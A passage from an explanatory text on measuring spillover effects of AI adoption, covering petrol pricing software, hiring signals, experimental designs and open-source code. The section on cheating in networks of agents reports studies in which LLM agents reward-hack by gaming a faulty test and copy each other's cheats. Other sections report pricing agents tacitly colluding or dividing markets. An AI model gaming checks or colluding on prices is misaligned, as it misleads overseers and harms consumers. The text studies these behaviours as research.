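Stations chose whether to adopt the software, so comparing adopters with other stations would not isolate its effect. Adopters were already in denser areas with more competition. A well-run station might be quicker to buy new software and also earn higher margins without it. Another station might buy the software because a new competitor was reducing its margins, which would make the software look useless. Comparing each station with its own past would remove permanent differences, but not the effect of a manager or competitor who arrived at the same time as the software.

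They used an *instrumental variable*, something that changes whether a unit receives the treatment but affects the outcome in no other way and shares no common cause with it. Suppose the stations of one petrol brand get help with buying the software and 40% adopt it, while the stations of another brand get no help and 10% adopt. Suppose also that average margins rise by 0.3 cents more at the first brand. If the help affects margins only by leading stations to adopt, those 0.3 cents come from the additional 30% of stations, so the effect per additional adopter is

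0.3 cents / 0.30 = 1 cent.

The estimate applies to stations that adopt the software because of the help. Stations that would have bought it anyway, or would never buy it, contribute nothing to either difference.

Assad and colleagues expected support from headquarters to affect whether stations adopted pricing software, because it had affected adoption of earlier technology. Their draft recounts that when Mobil introduced contactless payment in 1997, station owners had to install pumps costing up to $17,000 and got a $1,000 rebate for each. Headquarters' decisions about pricing software were not public either, so for each station the researchers used the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted the software as a proxy. In the draft, a rise of 10 percentage points in that share raised a station's own probability of adopting by about 6.5 percentage points.

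The instrument is plausible because a headquarters with hundreds of stations is unlikely to choose its technology to suit conditions at one of them. The draft reports that, among brands of similar size, adoption was unrelated to the population around their stations or the number of competitors. When the researchers replaced a station's brand with a random one, the effect disappeared, as expected.

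### One adopter or two

According to Clark and Ershov, adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average. But this average combines very different exposures. Assad and colleagues found no increase at stations with no competitor in their market. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. When only one station in a duopoly adopted, margins were similar to those in duopolies with no adopters.

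An exposure mapping is useful here because it shows that the effect depended on the rival's software, so the effect probably came from a change in how stations compete. If the software had instead made each station somewhat better at pricing, for instance by predicting demand, monopolists should have gained too. A reader who saw only the 15% might have settled on this second explanation.

Clark and Ershov describe one way this could happen. After every station in a market had adopted the software, a station became more likely to answer a rival's price cut immediately with its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. To see why this can keep prices high, suppose two stations each earn 13 a day at a high price and 10 a day during a price war. A station that undercuts its rival earns 20 a day until the rival responds, and then both earn 10 a day for a week before prices recover. Undercutting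 earns an extra 7 for each day the rival takes to respond, then costs 3 a day for seven days, or 21 in total, so it is profitable only if the rival takes more than three days to respond. It is never profitable against software that responds within the hour. But if only one station has the software, that station can still profit by undercutting its slower rival.

German stations already responded to each other in about an hour on average, so greater speed may explain less of the real increase than it does in this example. The increase may owe more to the software reliably following price cuts. According to the draft, margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which would fit software that gradually learns that undercutting doesn't pay.

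### How far to trust the petrol result

The study's main weakness is that nobody observed which stations adopted the software. Harrington (2024) writes that software from a Danish company, a2i Systems, "was widely adopted in Germany", but according to a footnote in the researchers' draft, a2i told them it had never been active there. This doesn't refute the study, because other companies sold similar products, but it shows how little outsiders know about which stations used which software. A station might also look like an adopter because it was reacting to a rival's software. The researchers argue that this can't be common, because in about 390 of the nearly 1,300 duopolies in their draft, only one station ever showed the signs of adoption.

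The largest effect rests on a small part of the data, because both stations adopted in only about 100 duopolies. The finding of no effect for monopolists is also less certain than it sounds. In the draft, their margins rose by an estimated 0.3 cents, with a standard error of 0.5, compared with 0.9 cents for stations with competitors. A true effect of 0.9 cents for monopolists would be well within the margin of error.

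Interference can also cross the market boundaries that researchers draw. The study treated each postal code as a market, but the average station was only 1.4 kilometres from its nearest competitor, so some "monopolists" must have had a competitor just across a postal boundary. The researchers also ran the analysis using a one-kilometre circle around each station as its market. Interference can also undermine the instrument, which is the brand's adoption of the software. If a brand's other stations adopt the software and raise their prices, a nearby station of the same brand may be able to charge more without adopting it. The brand's adoption would then affect that station's margin without changing whether the station itself adopts, which the method assumes does not happen.

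The estimated effect changed across versions of the paper. In the July 2020 draft, the average increase was 12% and the increase in fully adopting duopolies was nearly 30%. Six months later the estimates were 9% and 38%, and in the published version they were roughly 15% and almost 40%. It is safer to rely on the direction of the effect and the contrast between exposures than on any one percentage.

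Higher margins don't prove collusion, either. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows in a theoretical model that simple algorithms that react to rivals' prices can raise prices even when firms are competing. Collusion requires something more, such as a strategy of rewarding rivals for high prices and punishing them for low ones. Drivers pay the same extra cents in both cases, but a competition authority would need to know whether the firms colluded. Clark and Ershov point out that most competition laws would not prohibit a firm from adopting such software without communicating with its rivals.

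### Pricing by language-model agents

The German software predates today's language models. Many laboratory studies of algorithmic collusion used Q-learning, in which a program repeatedly tries prices and learns which are profitable. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reviews an experiment that tested whether language-model agents can arrive at high prices without being designed to collude. Some economists doubted that firms would use Q-learning programs, because they often need long training and competitors may be able to exploit them. These obstacles are much smaller for a language model, which comes already trained and can follow instructions in ordinary language. Sellers can already get help building such agents. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites Anthropic's published blueprint for merchant and shopping agents.

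The outcomes to measure include which products each firm sells, as well as prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language models ran firms that sold several products and decided how much of each to supply. The models could remember earlier rounds but could not message each other. They came to divide the market, each specialising in different products instead of competing over all of them. A researcher who tracked a single product might see one firm stop selling it and miss that the other firm had stopped selling a different one.

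Experiments like these have an advantage over the German data because a researcher can run the same simulated market with no agents, one or two, and so observe every exposure. But *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies give competing firms identical or nearly identical agents. Real firms use different models and instructions, update them at different times and have different information. The paper models firms that see their prices, sales and profits but not the demand behind them, and it treats collusion among their agents as fragile once the agents differ.

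If the effect depends on whether the firms use the same model, "both firms use AI" is too coarse a definition of exposure. Two firms with the same model may end up with high prices while two firms with different models compete as before, and an average over both pairs would be inaccurate for either. Clark and Ershov have the same concern about petrol stations. They could not see whether rivals in a market had bought the same pricing software, so they recommend that authorities carry out a census of it.

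*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) examines who gains when firms differ. If one firm raises its price first and its rival stays slightly cheaper, the rival may take most of the profit. The average margin would rise, but the firm that led might have done better without its agent. The exposure may even have to include customers. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of shopping agents, and consumers lose even though the platforms and sellers have no agreement.

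### When everyone can write a good application

In the petrol market, each station has a handful of rivals, and researchers can compare thousands of local markets. But some effects, which economists call *equilibrium effects*, occur through something that a whole market shares, such as a common price or employers' beliefs about what a good cover letter means. An equilibrium is a state in which nobody wants to change their behaviour, given what everyone else is doing. A new technology can move the market from one equilibrium to another.

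When people apply for the same job, raising one applicant's chance lowers the others'. Suppose 60 equally able people apply for one job, each with a chance of 1/60, or about 1.7%. One of them uses an AI tool that doubles the weight the employer gives to their letter. That person's chance rises to 2/61, or about 3.3%, and each other applicant's falls slightly, to 1/61. If all 60 use the tool, every letter has the same weight again and each chance returns to 1/60. The direct effect for the first user is large, but the total effect on applicants' chances is zero. Comparing users with non-users therefore gives too large a figure here, whereas it gave too small a figure in the example of the two firms.

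The total effect may still be harmful, because real applicants differ in ability. Suppose a carefully tailored letter takes an able worker one hour and a weaker worker three, and the better chance of getting the job is worth two hours' work. Only able workers write such letters, so employers can use the letters to recognise ability, even if the job involves no writing. Economists call such a letter a *signal*. Once AI reduces the time to a few minutes for everyone, both kinds of worker send tailored letters, and employers can no longer use the letters to recognise ability. The loss to an able worker who still writes without AI is a spillover effect, because that worker's own behaviour has not changed.

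Written applications seem to have worked this way on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short jobs. In the Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin explains that employers there receive around 60 applications within a few minutes and have little besides the workers' bids to choose by. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to measure how closely each application was tailored to its job post. They found that before language models became available, employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored applications, but afterwards they were not.

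This before-and-after comparison can't show what happened to hiring as a result, because other things changed over the same period. An experiment that gave AI to a random half of the workers couldn't show it either. Employers would adjust their beliefs about all letters, including those from the other half, so neither group would show what the market would be like without AI. The statistical theory of exposure mappings has the same problem. Aronow and Samii's standard confidence intervals require each unit's exposure to depend on a limited number of other units, a condition that fails if changing one unit's treatment changes everyone's exposure.

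Galdin and Silbert therefore used a *structural model*, a set of equations that describe how people make decisions, with unknown quantities that researchers estimate from data. In their model, applying takes effort, and a worker's effort produces a noisy signal of their ability. In equilibrium, more able workers send better signals on average, and employers take this into account when they hire. Galdin and Silbert fitted the model to the platform's data, then solved it again with the signal removed. They compared the two solutions to get the simulated shift in hiring from the most able workers to the least able.

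The model is useful because it describes a market nobody has observed, but for the same reason its answer depends on its assumptions. Nobody observes ability directly, so the estimate of it comes from how workers and employers behaved, and is sound only if they behaved roughly as the equations describe. If employers favoured tailored letters out of habit, and the letters had little to do with ability, losing the signal would do less harm than the model predicts.

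Experiments with more direct measures of ability or letter quality suggest smaller losses. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, evaluators judged written pitches from candidates whose real experience and expertise the researchers knew. Access to generative AI improved the pitches but made them more alike, and the lost information was equivalent to a 4% to 9% increase in screening errors. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments with cover letters. AI improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but brought no more interview invitations, because it mostly improved standard passages that recruiters care little about. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they valued good handwritten letters more, which suggests that they could still tell some of these from letters written with AI.

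Employers may also find other ways to judge applicants. When candidates could use AI, the evaluators in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* asked for about 6% to 9% more information of other kinds, such as background checks. This may restore some of the lost accuracy, but such checks cost more than reading a letter, and the employer pays for them even when the applicant wrote the letter without AI.

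## Which experiments can measure effects that spread?

In the invented market with two firms, randomising each firm separately revealed only half of the total effect. Researchers can get closer to the total effect by randomising larger units, such as whole towns or periods of time.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. A lottery gave half of them an AI assistant built into their email, meeting and document software. Access to the assistant reduced email time by 1.3 hours a week, from an average of 11.7, but did not change meeting time. Workers can change how they handle email on their own, but they need colleagues to agree to shorten a meeting, and only 11.9% of the median worker's close colleagues had the assistant. The effects were not clearly different for workers with more such colleagues.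 However, the lottery did not set the share of colleagues with access, and that share averaged only 37% even in the half of the sample where it was higher. The trial therefore can't show how meetings would change if everyone had the assistant.

### Randomising whole clusters

A *cluster-randomised* trial assigns people or firms in groups, so that those who affect one another receive the same treatment. To study pricing software, researchers might pick half of a country's towns by lottery and give the software to every petrol station in them. They could then estimate the total effect of adoption by comparing the two sets of towns. This comparison can't separate the effect of a station's own software from the effect of its rivals' software, because the stations in a town either all have the software or none do.

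The estimate also requires that towns have little effect on one another. *Embracing Spillover* (2026) describes a common precaution, the "fried egg" design, in which researchers exclude a buffer zone around each cluster from the analysis. People may still cross the boundaries. In a trial that released mosquitoes carrying a bacterium to reduce dengue fever, researchers ran an extra analysis to allow for participants who commuted between clusters. Drivers also commute between towns, and a petrol chain that sets prices nationally would link every town it serves. On an online marketplace such as Freelancer.com, where any employer can hire any worker, the whole market is one cluster.

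Clustering also makes a sample less informative, because people in the same cluster tend to have similar outcomes. The *intra-cluster correlation*, or ICC, is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters. It is 0 if members of a cluster are no more alike than strangers, and 1 if they are identical. With m people in each cluster, a trial needs more participants than an individually randomised one by a factor called the *design effect*:

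design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

With 50 people per cluster and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. A trial with 1,000 people in 20 such clusters therefore provides as much information as an individually randomised trial of about 290 people. Doubling the size of every cluster raises this effective sample size to only about 336, while doubling the number of clusters raises it to 580. Adding more people to the same 20 clusters can't raise it above 400. According to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, the ICC is typically between 0.01 and 0.10 in trials of training at clinical sites. Over that range, the effective sample size of the 1,000-person trial falls from about 670 to about 170.

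Trials of AI in teams already face this constraint. *Too Late to Prune* (2026) randomised 150 teams of three students to five conditions for a creative task. Because a team's members worked on a joint submission, the 450 students provided only 30 observations per condition. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.74 standard deviations between two conditions, which is a large effect, and could easily have missed smaller ones.

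### Varying the share treated

Researchers can separate direct and spillover effects with a *randomised saturation design*. They first randomly choose the share of people to treat in each cluster, then randomly choose which individuals to treat. The table shows invented results for an AI tool that helps people apply for jobs.

| Applicants with the tool | Hired, with the tool | Hired, without the tool | Hired overall |
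|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 36% | 26% | 31% |
| 100% | 31% | – | 31% |

In towns where half the applicants have the tool, the hiring rate is 10 percentage points higher for users than for non-users. But 4 of those points come from harm to non-users, whose hiring rate falls from 30% to 26%. Giving the tool to everyone raises the hiring rate by 1 point. A trial run only in towns where half the applicants have the tool would have measured the 10-point gap, but not the harm to non-users or the effect of giving everyone the tool.

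*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) used this design to study job-placement help for young, educated job seekers in France. The researchers randomly set the share of job seekers offered help at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% in each of 235 local labour markets. After eight months, people offered help were more likely to have a stable job than those who were not. The gains did not last and seem to have come partly at the expense of job seekers who received no help, especially where jobs were scarce. The programme had very little net benefit.

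The main drawback is that these designs need many clusters. Crépon and colleagues had an average of 47 markets at each of five levels, but most trials have far fewer. Liu, Shaikh and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*, test for spillovers by shuffling the levels among the clusters and checking how often a shuffle produces a difference as large as the real one. With two clusters at each of two levels, there are only six ways to arrange the levels, so even the most extreme result would turn up by chance one time in six, however many people the clusters contain. The method assumes that clusters don't affect each other and that only the number of treated neighbours matters. The second assumption would be wrong if a dominant firm's adoption had more effect than a small rival's.

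### Switching a system on and off

Some systems are too interconnected to divide into separate groups. A delivery company may have one pool of couriers for a whole city, so if AI assigns couriers to some orders, fewer are free for the rest. The company can instead run a *switchback* experiment, in which it turns the AI on and off for the whole city at random times. All orders delivered at the same time then receive the same treatment, and the company can estimate the total effect by comparing periods with the AI on and off.

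This works only if the effects of one period fade before or soon after the next begins. Suppose deliveries average 50 minutes without the AI and 40 with it, but the couriers need a day to get back into position after each switch, and deliveries average 45 minutes on that day. If the company alternates every two days, deliveries will average 42.5 minutes with the AI and 47.5 without. The estimated saving is 5 minutes, half the true figure. If the company discards the first day after each switch (the *burn-in* period), it gets the correct 10 minutes but uses only half the data.

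Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, calculated how much this carry-over slows the fall in error when the influence of the past shrinks exponentially over time. The error of a standard switchback experiment of length T falls in proportion to T^(−1/3), so halving the error takes an experiment eight times as long. Without carry-over, the error would fall in proportion to T^(−1/2), and an experiment four times as long would be enough. Well-chosen burn-in periods almost restore the faster rate.

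A company also has to know roughly how long the effects last. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes estimating this with a series of switchbacks designed for the purpose. The number of switches matters as well as the number of deliveries. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) warns that these experiments can produce many observations but few independent assignments. Thirty days divided into two-day periods may cover 100,000 deliveries but contain only 15 random choices. Switchbacks also require that people not adjust in advance. If office workers know that their AI assistant will return on Wednesday, they may save their reports until then, which makes Tuesday look unproductive.

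Many consequences of AI fade too slowly for this design. A queue as busy as the overloaded review desk's can take months to settle after a change. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a user's prompts and a model's responses affect how both behave later, and a user who has learned something from the AI will still know it after the company turns the AI off. Employers on Freelancer.com would not regain their trust in cover letters each time the site disabled its writing tool for a week.

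### Randomising both sides of a marketplace

Online marketplaces often randomise either customers or listings, and the choice can change the estimated effect. Suppose 100 customers want 12 holiday flats, and a site tests AI-written summaries of the flats. Customers book all 12 flats with or without the summaries, so the total effect on bookings is zero. If the site shows summaries to a random 50 customers, they may book 8 flats, leaving 4 for the other 50. The two groups' booking rates are 16% and 8%, so the summaries appear to double bookings. If the site instead adds summaries to 6 random flats, customers may book those first, but they still book all 12, so the estimated effect is correctly zero.

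*One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments* (Johari and Murthy, 2026) proves a more general version of this result for markets in which one side is much smaller than the other. Under fairly mild conditions, randomising the smaller side removes the main part of the bias, while randomising the larger side can leave it in place. Companies often prefer to randomise the larger side because it offers a bigger sample, but the smaller side limits the number of bookings, so the bigger sample adds much less precision than its size suggests. When customers are the smaller side, the result requires that they don't all want the same few listings. The result also concerns the total number of bookings, which may not be the outcome that matters to a customer who lost a flat to someone with an AI summary.

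Randomising both buyers and sellers can reveal interference. *Regression Adjustments for Double Randomization in Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) uses an example with 4 buyers and 8 sellers, in which 2 buyers and 4 sellers receive the treatment. Suppose the treatment is an AI feature that works only when both the buyer and the seller have it, which is true of 8 of the 32 possible pairs. In the other 24 pairs, 8 have the feature only on the buyer's side, 8 only on the seller's side, and 8 on neither. None of these 24 pairs can use the feature, so they should have similar outcomes if there is no interference. If buyers who have the feature buy less from sellers without it than other buyers do, the feature is probably diverting their purchases.

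This analysis assumes *local interference*, which means that a pair's outcome may depend on whether the feature works for that pair and on the shares of sellers and buyers who have it, but not on which sellers and buyers have it. The analysis would not detect a change that affects every pair equally, such as employers losing trust in all cover letters.

### Randomising decisions within an agent's run

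Effects can also spread over time within a single task, because an agent's early decision changes the choices it faces later. Micro-randomised trials, developed for health apps, randomise the same person many times. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) gives the example of HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking. At each decision point, the app either intervenes or does not, at random, and researchers count the user's steps over the next 30 minutes.

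*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to AI agents. Its main test used τ-bench Retail, a benchmark in which an agent helps simulated customers with their orders. The agent acts through *tool calls*, requests to software such as "cancel this order". For each call the agent proposed, a virtual coin toss determined whether it ran immediately or went to a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, for review. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. The outcome was whether the agent completed the task.

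Coin tosses decide which calls in a run are reviewed, so the effect of one review depends on whether later calls are reviewed too. Sawarni and colleagues therefore define three estimands. The *blip with randomised continuation* is the effect of reviewing one call when coin tosses decide which later calls are reviewed. The *blip with no-treatment continuation* is the effect of reviewing one call when no later call is reviewed. The *policy gain* is the effect of following a rule throughout the run, such as reviewing every order cancellation, compared with never reviewing anything.

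The effect of reviewing one call can differ greatly from the effect of a review policy, and it also depends on whether later calls are reviewed. Suppose one kind of call appears once in a tenth of all runs, is always wrong, and ruins the task unless a reviewer sees it immediately or repairs the damage at the next call. If a coin toss decides whether the next call is reviewed, reviewing the wrong call raises the chance of success from 50% to 100%. If there are no later reviews, it raises the chance from 0% to 100%. A policy of reviewing every such call raises the success rate across all runs by only 10 percentage points compared with no reviews, because nine runs in ten contain no such call.

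For the blip with randomised continuation, the researchers used *augmented inverse probability weighting*. A statistical model, fitted to other runs, first predicts the chance of success with and without a review. The estimator then corrects the predicted difference using the actual result. Suppose the predictions are 0.7 with a review and 0.6 without, and the reviewed run succeeds. With a review probability of 0.5, this decision contributes

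(0.7 − 0.6) + (1 − 0.7)/0.5 = 0.7.

If the reviewed run fails, it contributes 0.1 + (0 − 0.7)/0.5 = −1.3. A single contribution means little, but the average over many decisions estimates the effect. Poor predictions make the average noisier but don't bias it, because the researchers know the probability of a review.

The other two estimands are harder to estimate because few recorded runs follow a particular policy from start to finish. The researchers used *g-estimation*, which fits an equation for how the effect of a review depends on the situation, including the proposed tool and any earlier errors. They then subtracted the estimated effects of later reviews from each run's result to estimate what would have happened without those reviews. This estimate may be wrong if the equation leaves out something that changes a review's effect.

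The retail experiment ran each of two agents 2,280 times. For the weaker agent, GPT-5 nano, reviews improved success both for calls that read data and for calls that changed it. The benefit was clear for order cancellations and item changes but uncertain for payment changes. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviews of read calls had an average effect near zero, although reviews of calls that looked up account details helped. The researchers checked their policy estimates for GPT-5 nano by running nine policies directly, 456 times each. Both methods found a gain for all nine policies, and for eight of them the direct estimate fell within the original estimate's 95% confidence interval.

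Sawarni and colleagues collected 3,096 runs per agent in ToolSandbox, where agents carry out tasks on a simulated phone, and estimated effects for 49 groups of calls. With GPT-5 nano, reviewing the time and calculation calls raised the score by an estimated 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that group, reviewing calls that construct a timestamp raised it by an estimated 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). But with 49 groups, two or three such intervals would be expected to exclude zero even if reviews had no effect, so the researchers treat such results as candidates for a separate trial.

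The method assumes no interference, meaning that one run does not affect another. This is reasonable when every run has its own simulated shop. In a real shop, two agents might sell the same last item to different customers, or reviews for one customer might delay another. The experiment also measures task success inside a benchmark, so it is a model-level evaluation with a causal design. To measure downstream consequences, a shop could randomise real orders in the same way and count complaints or returns a month later.

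### Cheating in networks of agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies effects that pass from one agent to another. *Reward hacking* means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code written to fit particular tests. Agents could submit correct code and fail, report the faulty test, or cheat by making their code return the wrong answer. The 17 preregistered experiments included 20,111 agents from six models, with each agent counted once for each round it played.

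In several experiments, Vaid controlled what each agent saw. Cheating rose from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1 when one cheat, labelled as accepted, was added to a record of teammates' work. The agents' instructions stayed the same, so the increase is a spillover effect. In another experiment, adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

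Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 gpt-5.6-luna agents. Each agent could see the previous round's code from six neighbours. Every network contained one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest, leaving 191 free to choose. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

That contrast was not randomised. Vaid chose where to place the planted cheater, but the other agents became cheating neighbours through their own behaviour. Cheating also rose from round to round and varied between networks, which can produce a gap even without copying. For example, suppose 30% of agents cheat in one network and 5% in another, equally large network, for reasons unrelated to their neighbours. If each agent has six neighbours, about 88% of agents in the first network and 26% in the second have at least one cheating neighbour. Across both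 networks, 24% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheat, compared with 8% of the others. The experiments with controlled records are good evidence that agents copy cheats, but the gap between 44% and 2% does not measure how much copying occurred in the networks.

Vaid varied how each network was connected and whether its planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. After three rounds, 30% of agents cheated in networks without warnings and 12% in networks with them. Each figure comes from 764 agents in only four networks. Every network also had a planted cheater, so the experiment can't show how much cheating that one agent caused. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did after seeing an empty record. Some cheating in the networks may therefore have begun without a cheat to copy. The spread also depended on the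 task, since all 3,055 agents given a second problem followed the rule.

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) argues that each interacting population counts as one observation. After copies of a model discussed a budget for 30 rounds, their answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire had shifted more than those of copies that had no discussion. The paper estimates design effects of up to 1.91 for populations of eight agents. The design effect could be much larger in bigger networks. If the intraclass correlation (ICC) were 0.05, it would be 10.5 for 191 agents, and Vaid's 764 agents would provide as much information as about 73 independent ones.

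### From simulated agents to organisations

How far such results apply depends on the organisation. A company whose coding agents share a record of accepted work has conditions close to those in Vaid's experiment, and could repeat it by randomising which of its projects use hidden tests before accepting code. The finding that labelling work as accepted encourages copying is more likely to carry over than any particular percentage, because models and problems differ.

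Organisations run by people differ more from Vaid's simulation. Its agents were copies of one model, worked for a few rounds and lost nothing if they were caught cutting corners. A firm that sees a competitor cut corners may worry about lawsuits or its reputation, or may win customers by refusing to follow. As with pricing agents, a result among copies of one model may not hold for firms that use different models. Simulated networks can suggest which spillovers to look for, but estimating their size in an industry requires data from that industry. Vaid discloses owning equity in a start-up that builds simulations of enterprises, which benefits if such results carry over to real firms.

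### Why firms are hard to randomise

Companies seldom keep assigning something at random for long if it affects their profits. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a trial in which Alibaba gave an AI assistant to a random group of its 5,940 newer customer service agents. The trial lasted four weeks, and the company gave the assistant to everyone the next day, so no long-term comparison was possible. In the trial by Dillon and colleagues, each firm could buy at most 300 licences for the AI assistant being tested, too few to equip a large firm, and some workers in the control group obtained it anyway.

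Trials inside one company may also hold fixed things that would respond in a market. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes experiments at an online retailer that kept prices and other inputs the same for customers with and without AI. This isolates the effect of the AI, but the experiments can't show whether the retailer or its competitors would later change their prices.

Randomising competing firms is harder still, because a firm in the control group would have to refrain from using AI while its rivals adopted it. Researchers can randomise encouragement instead. *Mapping AI into Production* describes a field experiment with 515 start-ups, some of which received information about how other firms had reorganised production around AI. Those start-ups found 44% more uses for AI than the others. The experiment directly measures the effect of the information. To estimate the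 effect of AI from it, researchers must assume that the information helped firms only through their use of AI, but advice on reorganising production might well improve a firm that uses no AI.

Spillovers reach people who never agreed to take part, which makes these experiments ethically difficult. A firm can consent to a trial of pricing software, but its customers may pay more without knowing that the trial exists. In the French experiment, some job seekers who received no help seem to have lost out to those who did. Asking everyone in a town for consent is rarely practical, and anyone who refused would still face the town's petrol prices. Researchers can reduce the risk by setting limits on harm in advance and stopping the trial if it exceeds them, although stopping early may hide slower effects.

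One compromise is to randomise the order in which clusters receive a tool that a company or public body already plans to introduce everywhere. In this *stepped-wedge* design, every cluster starts without the tool, and those still waiting for it serve as the comparison for those that have it. The experiment only exposes people to a tool they would have encountered anyway, but the comparison ends when the last cluster receives it, often before competitors and customers have finished adapting.

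## What can be learned when nobody randomised the use of AI?

Most organisations adopt AI when it suits them. Researchers can still compare adopters with others, but they have to argue that the comparison is fair, which random assignment would have ensured. Open-source software is a good place to make such comparisons because GitHub keeps a public record of who proposed each change, who reviewed it and whether the project merged it. Researchers can use these records to compare the years before and after an AI tool arrived. The records also cover people who never chose to use AI, such as a volunteer who reviews code that someone else's AI assistant wrote.

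### Comparing changes instead of levels

Suppose a group of projects adopts an AI tool, and its average output rises from 100 commits a month to 130. (A commit is a saved set of changes to the code.) Over the same period, projects that did not adopt the tool go from 80 to 95. Comparing the groups afterwards gives a difference of 35, but adopters were already 20 ahead. Comparing adopters with their own past gives 30, but output was rising elsewhere too. *Difference-in-differences* subtracts the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters:

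(130 − 100) − (95 − 80) = 15.

Comparing the change in adopters' output with the change in non-adopters' output removes any permanent difference between the groups and anything that raised output equally in both. The comparison relies on *parallel trends*, the assumption that without the tool, the average output of both groups would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe what adopters would have done without the tool, so researchers usually check whether the two groups' output followed similar trends before adoption. Passing this check makes the assumption more plausible, but the check can't detect other changes that happen at the same time as adoption. If a project wins a grant, hires developers and buys an AI tool in the same month, it can pass the check even though the new developers would have raised its output without the tool.

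The assumption also depends on the scale on which the outcome is measured. In the example, non-adopters grew by 15 commits, or 18.75%. If adopters would have grown by the same percentage without AI, they would have reached 118.75 commits, and the effect would be 11.25 commits instead of 15. Most of the studies below analyse logarithms of their outcomes, so they assume that both groups would have grown by the same percentage.

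### When AI reaches the comparison group

Developers who use the tool at an adopting project may also send patches to projects that have not adopted it. Suppose 5 of the 15 additional commits among non-adopters came from such patches. Without AI, both groups would have grown by 10 commits, so the true effect on adopters is 30 − 10 = 20. The comparison gives 15 because it also subtracts the 5 commits that AI caused among non-adopters.

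*Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (Mealli and Viviens, 2025) proves this in general. When units can affect each other in any way, and both groups would have followed parallel trends if nobody had adopted, the method estimates the effect on adopters minus the spillover effect on non-adopters. Here that is 20 − 5 = 15. We cannot separate the two effects using these data. The estimate would also be 15 if adoption added 10 commits at adopting projects and removed 5 at the others, perhaps because contributors moved to the faster projects. An estimate of zero could mean that the tool changed the number of commits in both groups by the same amount.

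One remedy is to find comparison units too far away to be affected. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) does this for treatments whose effects reach only nearby places. Distance is harder to define in open source, where one person may contribute to otherwise unrelated projects.

### Projects that adopt at different times

Projects usually adopt AI at different times, which is called *staggered* adoption. For many years, economists analysed data like this with a *two-way fixed effects* regression, which assumes that each project has its own baseline, each month shifts all projects equally, and adoption has a single constant effect. The regression's estimate can be badly wrong if the effect grows over time. In the invented data below, adoption adds 10 commits in its first month and 30 in its second, and nothing else changes.

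| Project | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (adopts in month 2) | 100 | 110 | 130 |
| B (adopts in month 3) | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| C (never adopts) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The true effects are 10 and 30 commits for A and 10 for B, an average of 16.7. With only A and B in the data, the regression estimates an effect of zero. It uses A as a comparison for B in month 3. Since A gained 20 commits that month while B gained 10, adoption appears to have reduced B's commits. Adding project C raises the estimate to 10, which is still too low.

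Newer methods never use a project as a comparison once it has adopted the tool. The *imputation estimator* first fits project levels and monthly shifts using only observations without the tool, which here are all of C's months and the months before A and B adopted it. It then predicts what A and B would have produced without the tool, 100 commits each month, and subtracts this from what they did produce. These differences average 16.7, which is the correct value.

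### Short-lived speed and lasting complexity

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can change many files at once. Some teams store instructions for it in a configuration file alongside their code. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, found 806 GitHub projects with such a file and treated the date the file first appeared as the date of adoption. They estimated each project's probability of adopting from its earlier activity, including monthly figures for the previous six months. They matched adopters with 1,380 projects that had similar probabilities and the same main programming language but never added the file.

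The imputation estimator gave a three- to fivefold increase in lines of code added in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Over the whole period, lines added rose by an average of 29%, with no clear change in the number of commits. There were lasting increases of 30% in warnings from an automated code checker and about 41% in *cognitive complexity*, a measure of how hard code is to follow. In a further analysis that used values from earlier months as instruments, projects that accumulated more warnings and complexity went on to add less code. This suggests that the early speed created *technical debt*, shortcuts that make later work slower.

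The main threat to the study is that nobody knows which developers used which AI tools. A configuration file shows that someone set up Cursor, but others on the team may have ignored it. Projects without the file may have used ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, so the study compares Cursor with whatever developers used otherwise. If those tools also add complexity, the effect of AI compared with no AI is larger than 41%.

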